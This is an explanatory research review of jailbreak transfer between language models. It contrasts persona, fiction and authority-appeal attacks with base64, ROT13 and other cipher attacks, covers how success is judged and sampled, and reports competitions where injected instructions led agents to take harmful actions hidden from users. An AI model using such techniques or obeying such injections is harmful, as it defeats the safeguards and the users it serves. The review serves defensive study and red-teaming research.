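# Why some jailbreaks transfer between language models: semantic attacks, encoding attacks and the shared-representation explanation

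## What are semantic and encoding attacks, and when does an attack count as transferring?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. People usually find jailbreaks on one model, but some also work on other models, including those from rival companies. Researchers call this transfer. It is a security problem because an attacker can prepare an attack on a model running on their own computer and then use it against a commercial service. It is also a scientific puzzle, since separately trained models have no obvious reason to share a weakness.

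In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Angell et al. (2026) reported that jailbreaks that give the model a persona to play transfer far more often than jailbreaks written in cipher. They attributed the difference to similarities in how models represent meaning. Whether they are right depends partly on how each kind of attack is defined and on what exactly transfers from one model to another.

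### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network a large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). They use its errors to make small changes to its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text and refuses much less reliably than a finished chat model. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) asked six chat models directly for harmful help. The models refused every time, while base versions often complied.

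Models learn to refuse mostly in the second stage, post-training. Developers first train the base model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it to favour the better of two candidate answers (preference optimisation). Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) included safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, some of them jailbreaks that people had already used in the wild. Safety data of this kind is far narrower than the pretraining text, and one standard explanation of jailbreaks starts from that imbalance.

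*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. A closed-weight model is available only through its developer's website or programming interface. Developers cannot recall open weights after release, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models more easily. Open weights also let researchers who study transfer examine what happens inside the model.

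A language model contains a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token, and the layer updates each list using the tokens that came before. The last token's final representation determines which token the model is likely to produce next. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), the first version of the ICLR paper, examined 20 open-weight models, whose representations ranged from 1,024 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest.

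Lists of different lengths can't be compared directly, so the researchers compared which inputs lie close together in each model. Suppose that in two models, a question about baking bread lies close to a question about cakes and far from one about income tax. The two models then arrange these questions in a similar way. Representational similarity is the extent to which this holds over a large set of inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He used harmless prompts for the comparison so that two models would not look alike merely because both refuse the same things.

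### The two families

A semantic attack keeps the request in readable language and changes the context around it. The user assigns the model a character with its own rules, sets the request inside a story, cites an expert who approves of it, or argues for it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises earlier research that identified 131 online jailbreak communities and found that unrestricted personas, invented settings and claims of exemption from the usual rules recurred among them.

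*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) gives a stricter definition of a semantic attack, with two conditions. The prompt must be fluent text whose perplexity under a language model is no higher than that of ordinary writing, and it must contain no short string whose removal would stop the attack from working. The second condition is more useful. In a persona attack, the harmful content is the meaning of the whole prompt, so no short string can be removed to stop it.

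An encoding attack hides the request, or asks for the answer, in a form that a reader would have to decode. Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. ROT13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. Dropping the vowels is cruder, and a person can often still read the result. A harmless request shows what each method does:

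| Method | "How do I bake bread?" becomes |
|---|---|
| Persona | You are a village baker of forty years' standing, teaching an apprentice. How do I bake bread? |
| Fiction | Write a scene in which a grandmother shows her grandson how to bake bread. |
| Appeal to authority | Nutritionists recommend baking at home. To follow their advice, how do I bake bread? |
| Base64 | SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8= |
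| ROT13 | Ubj qb V onxr oernq? |
| Dropped vowels | Hw d bk brd? |

The families also differ in the weakness they exploit. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails, and most later work has kept their terms. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. Persona attacks largely work this way. Detailed instructions for playing a character make the model more likely to comply, and once it has begun to answer in character, a sudden refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

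Mismatched generalisation, the other failure they describe, fits encoding attacks. Pretraining text is broad enough that a large model learns base64 and can follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains few or no base64 requests, so the model hasn't learned to refuse them. The attack works only if the model can decode the request well enough to follow it and its refusal training doesn't extend to the decoded meaning. Otherwise, the model either produces nonsense because it can't decode the request, or understands the request and refuses it.

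Wei and his co-authors presented both failures as hypotheses. They were testing closed models such as GPT-4, so they could confirm them only indirectly, by building attacks based on each one and checking that these worked better than altered versions used as controls.

### Cases that fit neither family cleanly

Translation into a low-resource language, one with little text online, is the oldest attack that is hard to classify as semantic or encoding. Like a persona prompt, a prompt in Zulu is readable to anyone who knows the language, but the attack does not work through the prompt's meaning. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found that the mid-2023 GPT-4 complied with under 1% of harmful requests in English and with 79% when an attacker could pick the best of four such languages. They attributed this to mismatched generalisation, which is also how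 encoding attacks work. Some later small open-weight models had the same weakness. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and Qwen 2.5 7B with 74.9%.

Attacks written as poems are also hard to classify. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting harmful requests as poems raised success rates across models from nine providers. They class the method as a stylistic disguise and explain it by mismatched generalisation, because the poem preserves the meaning and alters only the surface. However, most poems would probably count as semantic attacks under the definition given by Pratap and his co-authors, since they are fluent and have no removable part. Style and meaning are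 also harder to separate than the label "stylistic disguise" suggests, because the hand-written poems expressed their requests through metaphor and narrative, and a narrative is already a kind of fictional frame.

Optimised suffixes fit neither category. An automated search produces a short string, usually meaningless to a reader, and the attacker appends it to a request. The request isn't encoded, and the suffix contains no argument. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known search method scored above 1,000 on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Their definition of a semantic attack excludes text with such high perplexity. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports that these suffixes still often work on models they weren't optimised for, which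 any theory that ties transfer to readable meaning has to explain.

The most common complication in practice is that an attack combines semantic and encoding methods. Wei and colleagues built attacks that encode the request in base64 and add plain-English instructions about how the answer must begin and which words it may not contain. Berezin and colleagues encoded a single sensitive word and, in half of their tests, attributed the request to a third person. The benchmark that Angell and colleagues used contains several such mixtures, alongside pure ciphers, persuasive arguments, optimised suffixes and demands for an unusual output format. A comparison between "semantic" and "encoding" attacks on that benchmark therefore depends on how the mixtures are classified. If a mixed prompt transfers, its readable instructions may be the reason.

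Red-teamers, who test models by attacking them, make roughly the same distinction between semantic and encoding attacks. The list of tactics given to prompt writers for *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety benchmark in English and Korean, has one entry for fiction and role-play and separate entries for encoded requests and encoded answers.

### Exact prompts, templates and techniques

Angell and colleagues call a jailbreak transferable when success on the source model, where someone found or selected it, implies success on the target model, where someone then tries it. In practice, researchers take the attacks that succeed on the source and measure what fraction also succeed on the target. Scoring success is itself a problem. The definition also doesn't specify what "the jailbreak" is, and the term can refer to three different things.

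In the narrowest kind of transfer, an attacker copies a prompt that worked on one model, the source, and submits it unchanged to another. Most of the evidence in the first version of the ICLR paper is of this type. The researchers combined 33 attack strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 fixed prompts, and ran every prompt on every model. The prompts came from a standard benchmark, so nobody had tuned them to the source model.

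A template is a prompt with a slot for the request. The attacker changes the request and keeps the persona or cipher instructions the same. An attack that works for many requests on one model is often called "universal", whether or not it also works on other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) uses the word this way for a suffix that an attacker can add to any harmful question.

In the broadest sense, an attack transfers if its technique, such as "use a persona" or "use a cipher", works on another model, even when the details have to be rebuilt for each one. Wei and colleagues described this kind of transfer when they observed that the same principles worked on GPT-4 as on its predecessor, "even if specific prompts require modification".

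Chang and colleagues show how much the transfer of a template can differ from the transfer of an exact prompt. They post-trained 150 one-billion-parameter models on the same safety data and tested them on prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 requests. Some templates were strong on every model and some requests were easy on every model, so any two models agreed to a degree on which prompts worked. The researchers then subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request to isolate the effect of each pairing. After this adjustment, models from the same pretraining run agreed far more closely than models from separate runs on the same data, and the gap in correlation rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Whether a template works especially well with a particular request seems to depend largely on chance differences between training runs.

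Their results also show that rankings can be misleading, because a template can lose first place and still work. The best template for one model was also the best for its counterpart from a fresh pretraining run in only 27% of model pairs. But the prompts that most often broke one model broke its counterpart only about 7% less often. The models were very small by current standards, and the study counted any failure to refuse as a success, even if the answer was useless.

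An encoding technique can transfer between models even when a specific prompt does not. Berezin and colleagues tested ten encodings, including Morse code, base64, riddles and short programs, with three levels of help in decoding. Some version worked on each of the six models, but the most effective encoding and amount of help varied with the model and the request. Someone who copies one cipher prompt from model to model will therefore see poor transfer, but may find that every model is vulnerable after trying ten ciphers on each.

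The survey *SoK* (2026) therefore uses one score for how evenly a method's success spreads across many models, and measures transfer separately. To test transfer, it built prompts on source models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 and then tried them on three other models.

### Three claims in one

The ICLR result is easy to repeat as a single sentence, but it contains three claims that need different evidence:

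1. Semantic attacks transfer more.
2. Encoding attacks transfer less.
3. Shared representations are the reason.

The first two statements are equivalent if they only compare the two families of attack. They differ when we specify how much each family transfers and in which sense. For example, persona prompts might transfer well as exact texts, while ciphers might transfer poorly as exact texts but well as a technique. A developer might also train a model against only one family, which would change the comparison without changing how models represent meaning. Angell et al. describe their analysis of personas and ciphers as qualitative.

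The third claim is causal and goes furthest. Its main support is an experiment in which the researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts. This made the two models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better between them. The experiment is evidence about transfer in general, but it does not by itself explain why personas should transfer better than ciphers. The conference abstract describes that pattern only as "consistent with the idea" of a shared representation space.

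Mismatched generalisation is a competing explanation for the same pattern. On this view, a cipher prompt fails on a second model because that model cannot decode it or because its developer included encoded requests in the safety training, whether or not the two models have similar representations. Angell and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that failures of generalisation cannot fully explain jailbreaks and that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the models' representations. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing models that decode a cipher equally well and had similar safety training, but represent ordinary text differently.

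## How is transfer measured, and what distorts the figures?

To compare how far two kinds of attack transfer, researchers must first decide which responses count as harmful help. Angell et al. ran 10,329 prompts on 20 models and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, about two million in all. People can't read that many, so another language model, called the judge, scored them. Changing the judge or the number of responses per prompt can change the result considerably.

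### The StrongREJECT judge

The judge came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It includes 313 forbidden requests in six categories, among them violence, disinformation and non-violent crime. Its designers picked requests that leading models refused, that had checkable answers, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

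The judge reads a request and a response, reasons about them in writing, and gives three marks. One records whether the model refused (1) or not (0). The other two rate how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales them so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. The final score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Suppose a model answers a request and the judge gives the answer 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.625. A refusal always scores 0, and so does nonsense if the judge gives it the lowest marks.

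To check the StrongREJECT judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses and used the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores were on average only 0.012 higher than the human ones. A simple search for refusal phrases, which many earlier studies had used, overrated responses by 0.484. It also ranked the attack methods in a misleading order, which had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, compared with 0.846 for the judge's ranking.

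### Strength, success and the transfer rate

Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Angell et al. therefore summarise the ten scores for each prompt with both a mean and a maximum. The mean, called attack strength, is what an attacker gets on an average try, while the maximum, called attack success, is what the attacker gets by trying ten times and keeping the best answer. If nine responses score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

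The transfer rate combines the two. The researchers take every prompt whose strength on the source model reaches a threshold, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9, and average the success of those prompts on the target:

transfer rate = mean success on the target, over prompts with source strength ≥ threshold

This test is strict for the source model and lenient for the target. The prompt with nine zeros would not qualify as a strong source attack, but the same ten scores on the target would add 0.9 to the total.

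A transfer rate also means little unless it is compared with the target's general weakness. If 60% of all the prompts work on a target, a transfer rate of 65% shows that success on the source only slightly raises the chance of success on the target. The rate depends on direction too. Suppose 100 prompts work on model A and ten work on model B, all of them among the 100. If each prompt counts as either a success or a failure, transfer is 10% from A to B and 100% from B to A, even though representational similarity is the same in both directions. In a February 2026 talk about the paper, Angell plotted representational similarity against a symmetric measure of transfer, with one value for each pair of models. A symmetric measure suits that comparison, but an attacker choosing which model to practise on needs the rate in each direction.

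### Why AUROC is not a transfer rate

The paper also uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well attack strength on the source predicts success on the target. Researchers first set a cut-off that divides the prompts into successes and failures on the target. AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher source strength than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success outranked every failure.

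AUROC can be high for a reason that has little to do with individual prompts. Imagine 100 persona prompts and 100 cipher prompts, and suppose that every persona prompt is stronger on the source than every cipher prompt. On the target, 80 of the persona prompts and 5 of the cipher prompts succeed, and which ones do so within each family is random. There are 85 successes and 115 failures, which make 9,775 pairs:

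| Success paired with failure | Pairs | Pairs that the source ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Persona with cipher | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Cipher with persona | 100 | 0 |
| Two prompts from the same family | 2,075 | about half, or 1,037.5 |

The source model's scores rank 8,637.5 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.88. Within either attack family, however, the AUROC is 0.5, so the scores don't predict which prompts in that family will succeed on the other model. The overall figure is high only because personas work better than ciphers on both models.

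The AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't measure how many attacks transfer. In the example, 80% of the persona prompts and 5% of the cipher prompts work on the target. If a target were so weak that 95% of prompts worked on it, regardless of their strength on the source, the transfer rate would be about 95% but the AUROC would be 0.5.

Calculating AUROC separately for each family or attack strategy would show whether the source model also predicts differences in transfer within each group. Chang and colleagues addressed a similar problem by adjusting for template strength and request difficulty. The same caution applies to any correlation between similarity and transfer that is calculated from a mixed set of attacks.

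### How many responses to sample

Angell et al. found that the ten scores for a single prompt hardly varied for most prompts. But for roughly a quarter of prompts, the gap between the lowest and highest scores was at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. A researcher who sampled only one response to a prompt in this last group could have recorded complete safety or complete failure.

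*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports the same problem on a smaller scale, with single-response tests misclassifying 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Changing the random seed flipped results less often at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in the choice of tokens, but many users run models at higher temperatures.

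Sampling each prompt only once is especially misleading in studies of transfer, because chance affects the results on both models. Suppose we test transfer between a model and an exact copy of it, using prompts that each get a harmful answer 30% of the time. If we take the prompts that worked on a single try on the original and try each once on the copy, only about 30% will work again, so transfer will look poor even though the models have identical weaknesses. With ten tries per prompt on the copy, about 97% will work at least once.

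The general formula appears in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This means that attack success, unlike attack strength, tends to rise with the number of responses, even though nothing about the model or the attack has changed. It also means that the gap between two families can shrink or disappear. Take a persona prompt that works half of the time and a cipher prompt that works one time in twenty:

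| Responses sampled | Persona prompt succeeds at least once | Cipher prompt succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% |

The persona prompt looks ten times as effective as the other prompt when they are compared on one response each, but equally effective when they are compared on a hundred. The claim that persona attacks transfer more often therefore applies only to a particular number of tries, unless the comparison uses average strength.

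Angell said in the talk that even ten responses were "nowhere near enough" to find rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to find them with fewer samples. The researchers alter the activations in a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from this copy. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Even without a jailbreak, some of the requests Angell showed led to harmful answers at rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, which a test with ten responses would almost always miss.

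Harmful requests can succeed without a jailbreak if they are tried enough times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one response each, but with 100 responses each, half got at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful. An attack therefore needs to outperform plain requests given the same number of tries. By this measure, an attack that succeeds on half of these requests in 100 tries adds nothing.

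Giving attacks unequal numbers of tries can reverse their ranking. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared a science-fiction template with an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. The template succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and rewording succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When they limited both to five responses, the template rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The lower limit also cut rewording from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success are similarly flawed, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

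### Refusal, inability and wrong answers

A keyword check counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it contains no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot help with that", even if the response doesn't answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open-weight models. The keyword check counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, the highest rate among the eight attacks they tried. A judge applying the StrongREJECT criteria counted it as successful in 2.7%, the lowest rate. The researchers inspected 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

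These were weak models, and a stronger one would understand Zulu better. But Souly and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4. They tried to reproduce the success that Yong and colleagues had reported with Scots Gaelic, one of the four languages behind their 79% figure, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. The 79% is better evidence that translation stopped GPT-4 from refusing than that GPT-4 gave useful help.

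If the source and target models both respond to a cipher prompt with nonsense, a keyword check records a success on each, and therefore a transfer. Angell et al. found in their own experiments that weaker judges made this mistake and overestimated transfer, so they chose StrongREJECT.

Keyword checks can make encoding attacks look stronger than they are, but scoring methods can also miss successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tried a third method, a classifier trained on human preferences, and it scored none of the science-fiction template's cases as successes. The judge with the StrongREJECT criteria scored 37.3% of the same cases as successes. The researchers had no independent labels to show which was right, and they had not validated their version of the StrongREJECT judge, which ran on a different model from the original. The classifier may handle stories badly. If so, it would make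 semantic attacks look weaker than they are.

StrongREJECT avoids counting nonsense as success, but its single score doesn't distinguish refusal from inability. A model scores 0 if it decodes a base64 request and refuses it, and also scores 0, or close to it, if it can't decode the request and gives a garbled reply. In the talk, Angell gave the example of a request for help with controlling another computer, written without vowels. The model didn't refuse, but it misunderstood the request and so gave a harmless explanation of how to use SSH, an ordinary tool for logging in to a remote machine.

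Two models can both look safe against a cipher attack when only one has recognised the harmful request. The other can't read the cipher and might comply if it could, so its low score could change with its abilities. This difference also matters when deciding whether mismatched generalisation or shared representations better explains poor transfer.

Researchers could separate the two cases with little extra work. The StrongREJECT judge already marks refusal separately, so a study can report the refusal rate as well as the final score. It can also send harmless requests in the same cipher and count how many the target answers correctly. Souly and colleagues ran two related tests to see whether jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities. In one, they used Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any drop in its scores had to come from reduced ability. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice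 questions with jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. From reading responses, they also had the impression that unusual encodings in particular often seemed to reduce capability.

### The jailbreak tax

A judge who doesn't know the right answer may rate a fluent but wrong answer as specific and convincing. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They needed questions with known answers that a model would refuse, so they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology.

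They did this in three ways. They told a model in its standing instructions not to answer questions on the topic, fine-tuned it to refuse them, or reworded arithmetic problems to mention things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. Rewording might make a problem harder, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept a problem only if the model solved its harmless version. They then applied eight attacks and checked the answers. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

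jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions on which the attack got an answer, so a refusal doesn't raise the tax.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems in a test set. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave about 8% of problems solved. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. On one of the reworded problems, a jailbroken model gave a detailed explanation but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

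Teaching the models to refuse didn't cause the loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning a model to answer again restored most of its accuracy, and an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance lowered accuracy only slightly. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack got an answer and how much it lowered accuracy.

None of the eight attacks was a cipher, so the study can't show whether encoding attacks degrade answers more than semantic ones. It does show that attacks in readable language can degrade answers, since PAIR mostly works through role-play, fictional scenarios and emotional appeals. In one version of the attack, Nikolić and colleagues even told the rewriting model not to change the question itself. A persona prompt can therefore "transfer" in that both models comply, yet give the attacker much worse help than either model could normally provide.

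### Which attacks enter the comparison

The transfer rate covers only prompts that were strong on the source. This matches how an attacker would choose prompts to reuse, but the selected prompts aren't typical of their family. If 60 of 100 persona prompts reach the threshold and 3 of 100 cipher prompts do, the overall transfer rate almost entirely reflects the persona prompts, and the cipher rate is based on only three prompts. Raising the threshold makes this distortion worse. A cipher prompt that gets a perfect score on four tries in ten has a strength of only 0.4 and is excluded, although it would be very useful to an attacker who could try it ten times.

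Picking the best of many attacks inflates the figures further. Souly and colleagues tested 37 attack methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. The best single method scored about 0.74 on each model. When they picked the most effective method separately for each request, the scores rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. Some of that increase is real, because an attacker can also try 37 methods, but some may come from luck and judging errors, since the highest of many noisy scores is often one the judge set too high. Prompts chosen this way on a source model should therefore score somewhat lower when tested again, even on the same model.

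Angell et al. also did not adapt any prompts to the target model, even in a further test where they optimised suffixes against the source model. This is the right design for measuring whether exact prompts transfer, but it underestimates what an attacker with access to the target could do. The underestimate is probably larger for ciphers, because the best encoding varied so much between models in the tests by Berezin and colleagues.

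Fixed prompts may favour semantic attacks in another way. The benchmark's collection includes prompts made with PAIR, which keeps rewriting a request until some model gives a useful answer, so these prompts have normally been selected for success before the experiment begins. A ROT13 prompt is produced by mechanical substitution, without a check that it works on any model. A fair comparison would give ciphers the same chance to improve, for instance by trying several encodings and sets of instructions on the source model and keeping the best one for each request.

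## Which kinds of attack transfer between models, and how far?

Angell et al. say in the abstract of their ICLR paper that persona jailbreaks transfer "far more often" than ciphers, but they give no transfer rates there, so personas might transfer twice or twenty times as often.

### One persona on 20 models

The abstract doesn't define "persona-style" either. In the February 2026 talk, Angell used the term broadly to cover PAIR and the benchmark's five persuasion strategies, which cite an expert, claim a research purpose or argue for the request. Many of these prompts don't ask the model to play a character. If the paper groups attacks as Angell did in the talk, its finding is about semantic attacks in general.

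Angell also said that a persona attack known as AIM worked extremely well on about three to six of the 20 models but was not very strong on the others. The prompt asks the model to play an amoral character in a story, and the attacker adds a harmful request at the end. Its average strength on Qwen 2.5 7B was almost 0.9 over the 313 requests, and Angell recalled that it also broke the Gemma 2 models. Llama 3.1 8B refused the example Angell showed.

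These numbers imply that AIM transfers badly. If it works on three of the 20 models, an attacker who succeeds with it on one of them and then picks another model at random has a 2 in 19 chance (11%) of picking one where it also works. If it works on six, the chance is 5 in 19 (26%). AIM is an extreme case, since Angell chose it partly because its strength differed so much between models, but it shows that a readable attack doesn't necessarily transfer well.

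A set of personas can still work on most models even if each persona works on few. If eight persona templates each work on a random quarter of models, about 90% of models will be vulnerable to at least one of them, because the chance that all eight fail is 0.75^8, or about 10%.

AIM may also have transferred less well than a less familiar persona would have, because developers can add public jailbreaks to their safety training, as Chang and colleagues did in their experiment. If some of the developers of these 20 models did this with AIM, it would fail on their models however similar the representations were.

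### Larger and more recent tests

The 20 models all date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Evidence on newer and larger models comes from studies of poems and stories, from public competitions and from government tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a competition held in March and April 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried public jailbreaks on Chinese and American models for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). These studies measure different things:

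| Study | Attacks | Models | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell et al. | 10,329 prompts from 33 strategies | 20 | Success on a target of prompts that were strong on a source |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Harmful requests written as poems | 25 | Success on each model separately |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 4,700 successful competition entries | 19 | Success on a target of attacks that had worked on a source |
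| Dziemian and colleagues | 2,679 successful competition entries | 15 | Success on a target of attacks that had worked on a source |
| CAISI | 30 public jailbreaks | GLM-5.2 and several US and Chinese models | Success of whichever jailbreak works best on each model |

Only Angell et al. set out to compare personas with ciphers. The other studies are more useful for showing how many models a readable attack can transfer to and what limits that transfer.

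### Poems and stories

Bisconti and colleagues found that hand-written poems got harmful answers 62% of the time on average across 25 models, and over 90% of the time on some providers' models. When they had a language model turn requests into verse, the average was about 43%. Both rates were well above those for the same kinds of request in prose. The hand-written poems were curated, so the 19-point difference between them and the machine-written ones may reflect the writers' skill, the selection of the poems or both.

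A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), tested 40 prompts that set harmful requests inside stories. The researchers call both the poetry and story methods universal because each had some success on every model family without changes for particular models. By this definition, an individual poem or story doesn't have to work on every model.

We also can't infer the transfer rate from a high success rate on every model. Suppose 62 out of 100 poems work on model A and 62 work on model B. At least 24 poems work on both, and all 62 might, so the transfer rate from A to B could be from 39% to 100%. To measure transfer, researchers would have to publish the results for each poem on each model.

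The poems show that an attack in readable language can work on models from many companies without being rewritten for each one. That fits the idea that models represent meaning in similar ways, but it would also happen if several companies had left verse out of their safety training, which is how Bisconti and colleagues explain their result. In the follow-up, the researchers attribute the success of stories mainly to competing objectives, but they think that competing objectives and gaps in safety training probably both play a role in poems and stories alike.

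The benchmark used by Angell et al. has a strategy called "Poems", in which the prompt asks for several harmless poems and then for an answer to the harmful request in ordinary prose. The results for the 20 models therefore don't show how well requests written in verse transfer.

### Competition attacks replayed on other models

The competitions give much better evidence about whether exact prompts transfer, because the organisers took attacks that had worked on one model and ran them on others. The competitions tested agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Many of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Unlike an ordinary jailbreak, in which the user asks for forbidden help, an injection makes the agent act against its user, often by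 doing something that would be harmless in another context.

In the 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. They could attack an agent in conversation, which worked 5.7% of the time, or through planted text, which worked 27.1% of the time. The attempts closest to ordinary jailbreaks, in which people asked an agent directly for prohibited content, succeeded 4.8% of the time. Automated judges scored the entries, and human experts reviewed an entry if the participant appealed.

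*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition whose organisers kept up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and task and replayed them on 19 models. It reports that attacks on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker models too, and that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. The attacks also worked on some models that hadn't been in the competition, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

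In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action and a language model judged the reply. If an agent obeyed the attacker but told the user what it had done, the attack normally counted as a failure, so the figures understate how often agents obeyed.

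The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on the original 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. They depended heavily on which model the attack had originally broken:

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
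| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that succeed against resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that attacks differ in strength and models differ in resistance. An attack strong enough to break the most resistant model will usually break the rest. An attack that breaks a weak model may itself be weak, so it will often fail elsewhere. This would produce most of the pattern in the table even if the models had nothing in common beyond being more or less resistant to attack.

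A single scale can't easily explain why models from one developer share particular weaknesses. Similar representations might, but these models often also share training data and safety methods, and the competition results can't separate these causes.

The high transfer rates from Claude Opus 4.5 also call for caution because they rest on only 44 attacks. In addition, participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so an attack recorded as a success on Opus may have been developed on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated transfer rates.

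Chance, by contrast, lowers the measured transfer rates. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had broken, and even on the Claude and GPT models, repeats succeeded only 50% of the time or somewhat more. A transfer rate of 44% therefore looks less like a failure to transfer, since the same attacks might work only half the time on their original target.

The overall figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers replayed each attack on the model it had originally broken as well as on the others. On Claude Opus 4.5, the 2.5% success rate represents about 67 attacks, and at least 22 of these must have come from the 44 that had already broken it. Attacks from other models therefore succeeded at most about 1.7% of the time.

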